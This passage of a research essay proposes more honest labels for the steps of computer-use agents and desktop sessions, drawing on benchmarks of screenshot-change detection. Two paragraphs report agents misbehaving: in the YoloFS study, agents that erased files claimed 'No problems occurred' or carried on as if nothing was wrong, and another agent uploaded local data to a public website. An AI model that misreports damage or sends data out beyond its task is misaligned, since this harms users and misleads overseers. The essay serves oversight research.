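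A smaller experiment provides better evidence. The researchers converted three runs of each task to text in this way and asked a model which run came closest to completing it. When at least one of the three had succeeded, the model picked a successful run 85% of the time, compared with 70% for a random choice. The text therefore preserved some information about outcomes. The agents' own descriptions might have worked equally well, but the researchers did not test them.

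### Whether models notice what changed

This approach works only if the model sees the change. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tested models on 1,550 pairs of desktop screenshots, taken just before and after one action. The models had to identify whether the person had clicked, dragged, scrolled, typed text or pressed a key command. The best model scored 0.80 out of 1 on a measure that gives the five kinds of action equal weight, but no model named the exact key command more than 46.4% of the time. A labeller should therefore also receive the recorded keystrokes, and use the screenshots to find out what the keystrokes did.

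Some right answers also come from knowing what people usually do. In *EvoGUI*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a click, typing or a selection had led from one web page to the next. One model was right 57.5% of the time with the screenshots and 43.1% of the time with black images instead, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Developers could run the same check on a labeller to see how many of its labels stay the same when black images replace the screenshots.

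Small changes are especially hard to find. In *DiffSpot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered one detail of a web page at a time, such as the thickness of some letters, and asked models to list the differences. The best model found 40.7% of the changes. Most of the changes were subtler than an error message or a new file in a folder, but the number of changed pixels did not predict which ones the models found.

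Other tests suggest that a more specific question or special training helps. In *VDiff-Bench* (2026), where models chose among four answers, the four strongest models reported wrongly chose "no difference" for only 0.5% to 12.1% of questions. In *Beyond Pixel Diffs* (2026), models trained to describe changes in web pages identified 93.6% to 96.2% of the real changes.

However, models can still fail to notice that something is missing when asked a specific question about it. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed an essential part of the subject from each of 452 pictures and asked nine current models about that part. The models correctly answered that it wasn't visible in 39.6% to 70.1% of the edited pictures. Asking "Is the copy in the folder?" after a refused paste might produce a similar share of wrong answers.

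### Changes that the screen doesn't show

A screenshot leaves out much of a computer's state. Pillai and colleagues give the clipboard and unsaved changes as examples, and note that a saved and an unsaved document may differ by a single character in the title bar. The recorder may also take the screenshot before a slow program has finished. Human reviewers discarded 43% of the candidate pairs for the test of single actions because the change was ambiguous or could have had more than one cause.

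For files, the operating system can supply the missing evidence. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built a file system called YoloFS that lists which files each command created, modified, deleted or renamed, and holds back the changes until the user accepts them. They had studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including one in which the agent announced "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. In 68% of the reports that described actual or demonstrated harm and included the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing was wrong.

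The researchers then gave agents 11 tasks with hidden side effects. With YoloFS, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of them. In the other three, the agents took the changes to be part of the job. So even with better evidence, a model can still interpret a harmful change as serving the usual purpose.

In the spreadsheet example, YoloFS would list a new file after a successful paste and nothing after a refused one. Its list would look the same whether the new file was a backup or a draft, until someone edited the draft. A program could detect the duplicate without a language model by comparing the new file with those already in the backup folder.

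Some actions also send data elsewhere. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a tool that records an agent's network traffic and system calls (programs' requests to the operating system). The paper also mentions a case, disclosed by OpenAI, in which an agent already had the right data on its own machine but uploaded it to a public website to get a link it could cite. The label "Get a link for the citation" would state the agent's purpose correctly but leave out the upload, which a record of network traffic would show.

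However, these records don't include the purpose of a step. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a wide gap between an agent's intent, expressed in ordinary language, and a large stream of low-level system events. A labeller can use the events to establish the outcome but needs other evidence to establish the reason.

A labeller also needs a rule for steps without a screenshot. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) instructs a model that judges agents' runs to accept a result that appears in a tool's output, even when no screenshot shows it, and to reject a claim that appears only in the agent's final message. The same rule would suit step labels, which should leave the outcome open if no screenshot, tool output or system record shows it.

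### Using later events

An edit to the copied spreadsheet may come long after the paste. Jiang and colleagues use such later events to group a log into steps. In their method, Task Model Induction, a model first describes each logged event and may write "not sure" for details that aren't visible. A model then groups the events into small operations, working backward from the end of the session because only later events can confirm that a document reached its new state. Finally, a model groups the operations into larger activities, working forward because the start of an activity depends on what came before it.

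In the draft case, a model working backward reads the edit before the copying. It can then use the edit to label the copying, provided that it receives both in the same part of the log.

The rule that groups failed attempts with the operation the person was trying to complete can produce wrong labels. It works if the operator fixes the folder's permissions and pastes again, because the group ends with a copy in the folder. But if the operator gives up, the group may still get a name that describes a success. Requiring the model to add "not completed" when it can't find the new state would help.

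The finished model of a task offers some protection against misleading labels. Each part has an objective, which describes the result the work required, and a procedure, which records what the person did, including failures. A reader who sees both can notice if the result never came about, but an interface that shows only the objective would hide this.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 38 recorded work sessions, using two language models as judges. The table shows the share of step descriptions that each judge rated accurate.

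| Method | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow summaries by Wang and colleagues' software | 30.3% | 68.6% |
| One prompt for the whole task model | 23.4% | 47.8% |
| Procedures without objectives | 63.2% | 76.6% |
| Full method | 74.9% | 87.8% |

The two judges disagreed widely about the workflow summaries, but both ranked the full method first. Its score also varies between runs, and three further runs averaged 69.1% with GPT-5.5 as judge. The judges compared the descriptions with the task instruction and a trace of activities, not with the screenshots, so they may have missed errors already in the trace.

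The method did worse where people were correcting errors. GPT-5.5 accepted 66.7% of the descriptions for those parts of the sessions, compared with 79.9% for parts without errors, repetition or detours. A refused paste would fall in the first group, and such corrections occurred in 89% of the sessions.

Waiting for later events also delays the label, but an interface could show "Copying the customer file" during the step and replace it when the evidence is available.

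### A label in three parts

Better evidence helps little if the labeller has to fit it into a phrase like "Back up the customer file". A three-part label has separate fields for the act, the outcome and the supposed purpose, which is the labeller's best account of why the operator acted. The labeller may write "unclear" in any field.

| Case | Act | Outcome | Supposed purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real backup, requested in writing | Copied the customer file to the Archive folder | The copy is in the folder | Backup, according to the user's instruction |
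| Read-only folder | Tried to copy the customer file to the Archive folder | Refused; no copy in the folder | Unclear; usually a backup |
| Duplicate backup | Copied the customer file to the Archive folder | The copy is in the folder; an identical backup already existed | Unclear |
| Draft, with the later edit in the log | Copied the customer file to the Archive folder | The copy is in the folder | Probably a draft, because someone edited the copy |
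| Draft, with a log that ends at the paste | Copied the customer file to the Archive folder | The copy is in the folder | Unclear; usually a backup |

"Usually" and "probably" mean different things in the last column. "Usually a backup" describes the office's habits, so the reader won't mistake it for evidence about this copy. "Probably a draft" needs evidence from the log, and the label states that evidence.

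The interface could show two of the three fields in the list, as in "Copied the customer file to Archive" or "Tried to copy the customer file to Archive (refused)", and keep the purpose one click away.

Parts of this format already exist. *GenMem* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, includes separate fields for the decisive steps, the evidence, signs of success, signs of failure and notes on weak evidence. UI-Evol produces revised instructions that put each purpose on its own line. Cohen and colleagues deleted their model's guesses about intent, whereas a three-part label keeps the guess and marks it as a guess.

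Allowing "unclear" lets a labeller fail in a new way, by writing it for every step to avoid mistakes. In the DiffSpot test, two models correctly reported no difference for every unchanged page but found only about 4% and 5% of the real changes. Developers should therefore count how often a labeller writes "unclear" when the log contains the answer.

### Whether readers need purposes

One objection is that people read step labels to find out what the work was for. A list of a hundred accurately described acts would be tedious, and many readers would stop before they reached the refused paste.

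The results from Task Model Induction support this objection. With the full method, 74.9% of step descriptions were accurate, compared with 63.2% without objectives. The researchers explain that a model working only from procedures often missed the purpose of the actions and merged separate activities. Knowing the purpose therefore also seems to help a labeller describe the actions.

A three-part label keeps the purpose, but in a long list it would be better to state the purpose once for a group of steps. The heading could be "Prepare the customer mailing", taken from the user's written instruction, with the individual acts listed beneath it. The evidence for the purpose is strongest at this level because users usually give instructions for whole tasks. Failures should also appear in the heading, as in "Prepare the customer mailing (backup not made)", since a reader may never open the list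 below.

Readers might still ignore the word "probably" and remember only "backup". The studies of people reviewing agents' runs did not test labels that mark guesses, so it isn't known whether marking them would make readers more careful. If it doesn't, leaving out weakly supported purposes would be safer.

### Testing labels with minimal pairs

Developers also need to find out whether a labeller uses the evidence it receives. Overall accuracy is a poor guide. In the office where nine out of ten copies are backups, a labeller that always writes "back up" scores 90% without recognising a single draft. One that gets all the backups and 30% of the drafts right scores only slightly higher:

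0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 30% = 93%

The models tested on pictures with missing parts did better on usual cases than on unusual ones. They were correct on 94.2% to 99.8% of the original pictures, so a test with few edited pictures would have made them look excellent.

The one-in-ten figure applies only to the invented office, and unusual steps may be more common elsewhere. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) reports that 51.24% of successful agent runs contained at least one detour or unproductive loop. That is a share of runs, not of steps, but it suggests that labellers will regularly meet such steps even in successful runs.

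A test with minimal pairs would give the unusual cases equal weight. The design proposed below keeps the input events the same within each pair.

| What differs within the pair | What should change in the label |
|---|---|
| The folder accepts the paste or refuses it | The act and the outcome |
| An open backup folder does or doesn't already contain an identical file | The note about the existing backup |
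| Someone later edits the copy or leaves it alone | The supposed purpose |
| The clock shows a different time | Nothing |
| The folder accepts or refuses the paste, but the log contains no evidence of the result | Nothing; the outcome should be "unclear" both times |

A labeller would pass a pair only if both its labels were right. The labeller that scored 93% would then pass 30% of the pairs of backups and drafts, and the one that scored 90% would pass none. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on the 30% would be about nine percentage points.

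The last two rows prevent a labeller from passing by changing its wording at random or by guessing. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) includes a similar control in a test of agents' decisions. The researchers edited only the agent's last observation, sometimes in a way that should change its next action and sometimes in a way that shouldn't.

An experimenter can easily make the first pair by replaying the same keystrokes on a virtual machine and changing only the folder's permissions. For pairs that differ in purpose, the experimenter must know each person's reason in advance. The experimenter could ask one person to make a backup and another to prepare a draft, then select pairs of recordings in which both pressed the same keys up to the paste.

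People should compare the labels, at least at first. Khatib and colleagues, whose test of code summaries is the closest published model for this one, rejected automatic scores based on shared words because two descriptions can mean the same thing in different words. They also rejected rebuilding the program from its summary, because errors in doing so could hide a small change.

Scores based on similarity of meaning may not work either. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) converted summaries of coding agents' runs to numerical representations and measured the distances between them. For runs on the same task, the average distance was 0.158 between a successful and a failed run, 0.143 between two successful runs, and 0.163 between two failed ones. The distances barely reflected whether the runs succeeded, which could be due to the summaries or the measure.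 Either way, an automatic score could treat "Copied the customer file" and "Tried to copy the customer file" as nearly the same label.

### Keeping the cost down

Checking every event would be expensive. Task Model Induction uses two prompts to describe each logged event, and the 38 sessions averaged 1,282 events in about an hour of active use. That is more than 2,500 model calls per session before any grouping, many of them with screenshots. Keeping the screenshots also creates a privacy risk, and Jiang and colleagues recommend considering removing private information before processing them.

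A labeller doesn't need this much detail for every step. It could first merge keystrokes into larger actions, then compare screenshots only at the end of each step. Ordinary programs can check whether a file exists, matches another file's contents, or whether a command returned an error. The effort saved could go to steps that delete, overwrite or send something, and to earlier steps that make these actions safe. If an agent is about to edit the original customer file, it's worth using an extra screenshot to check that the backup exists.
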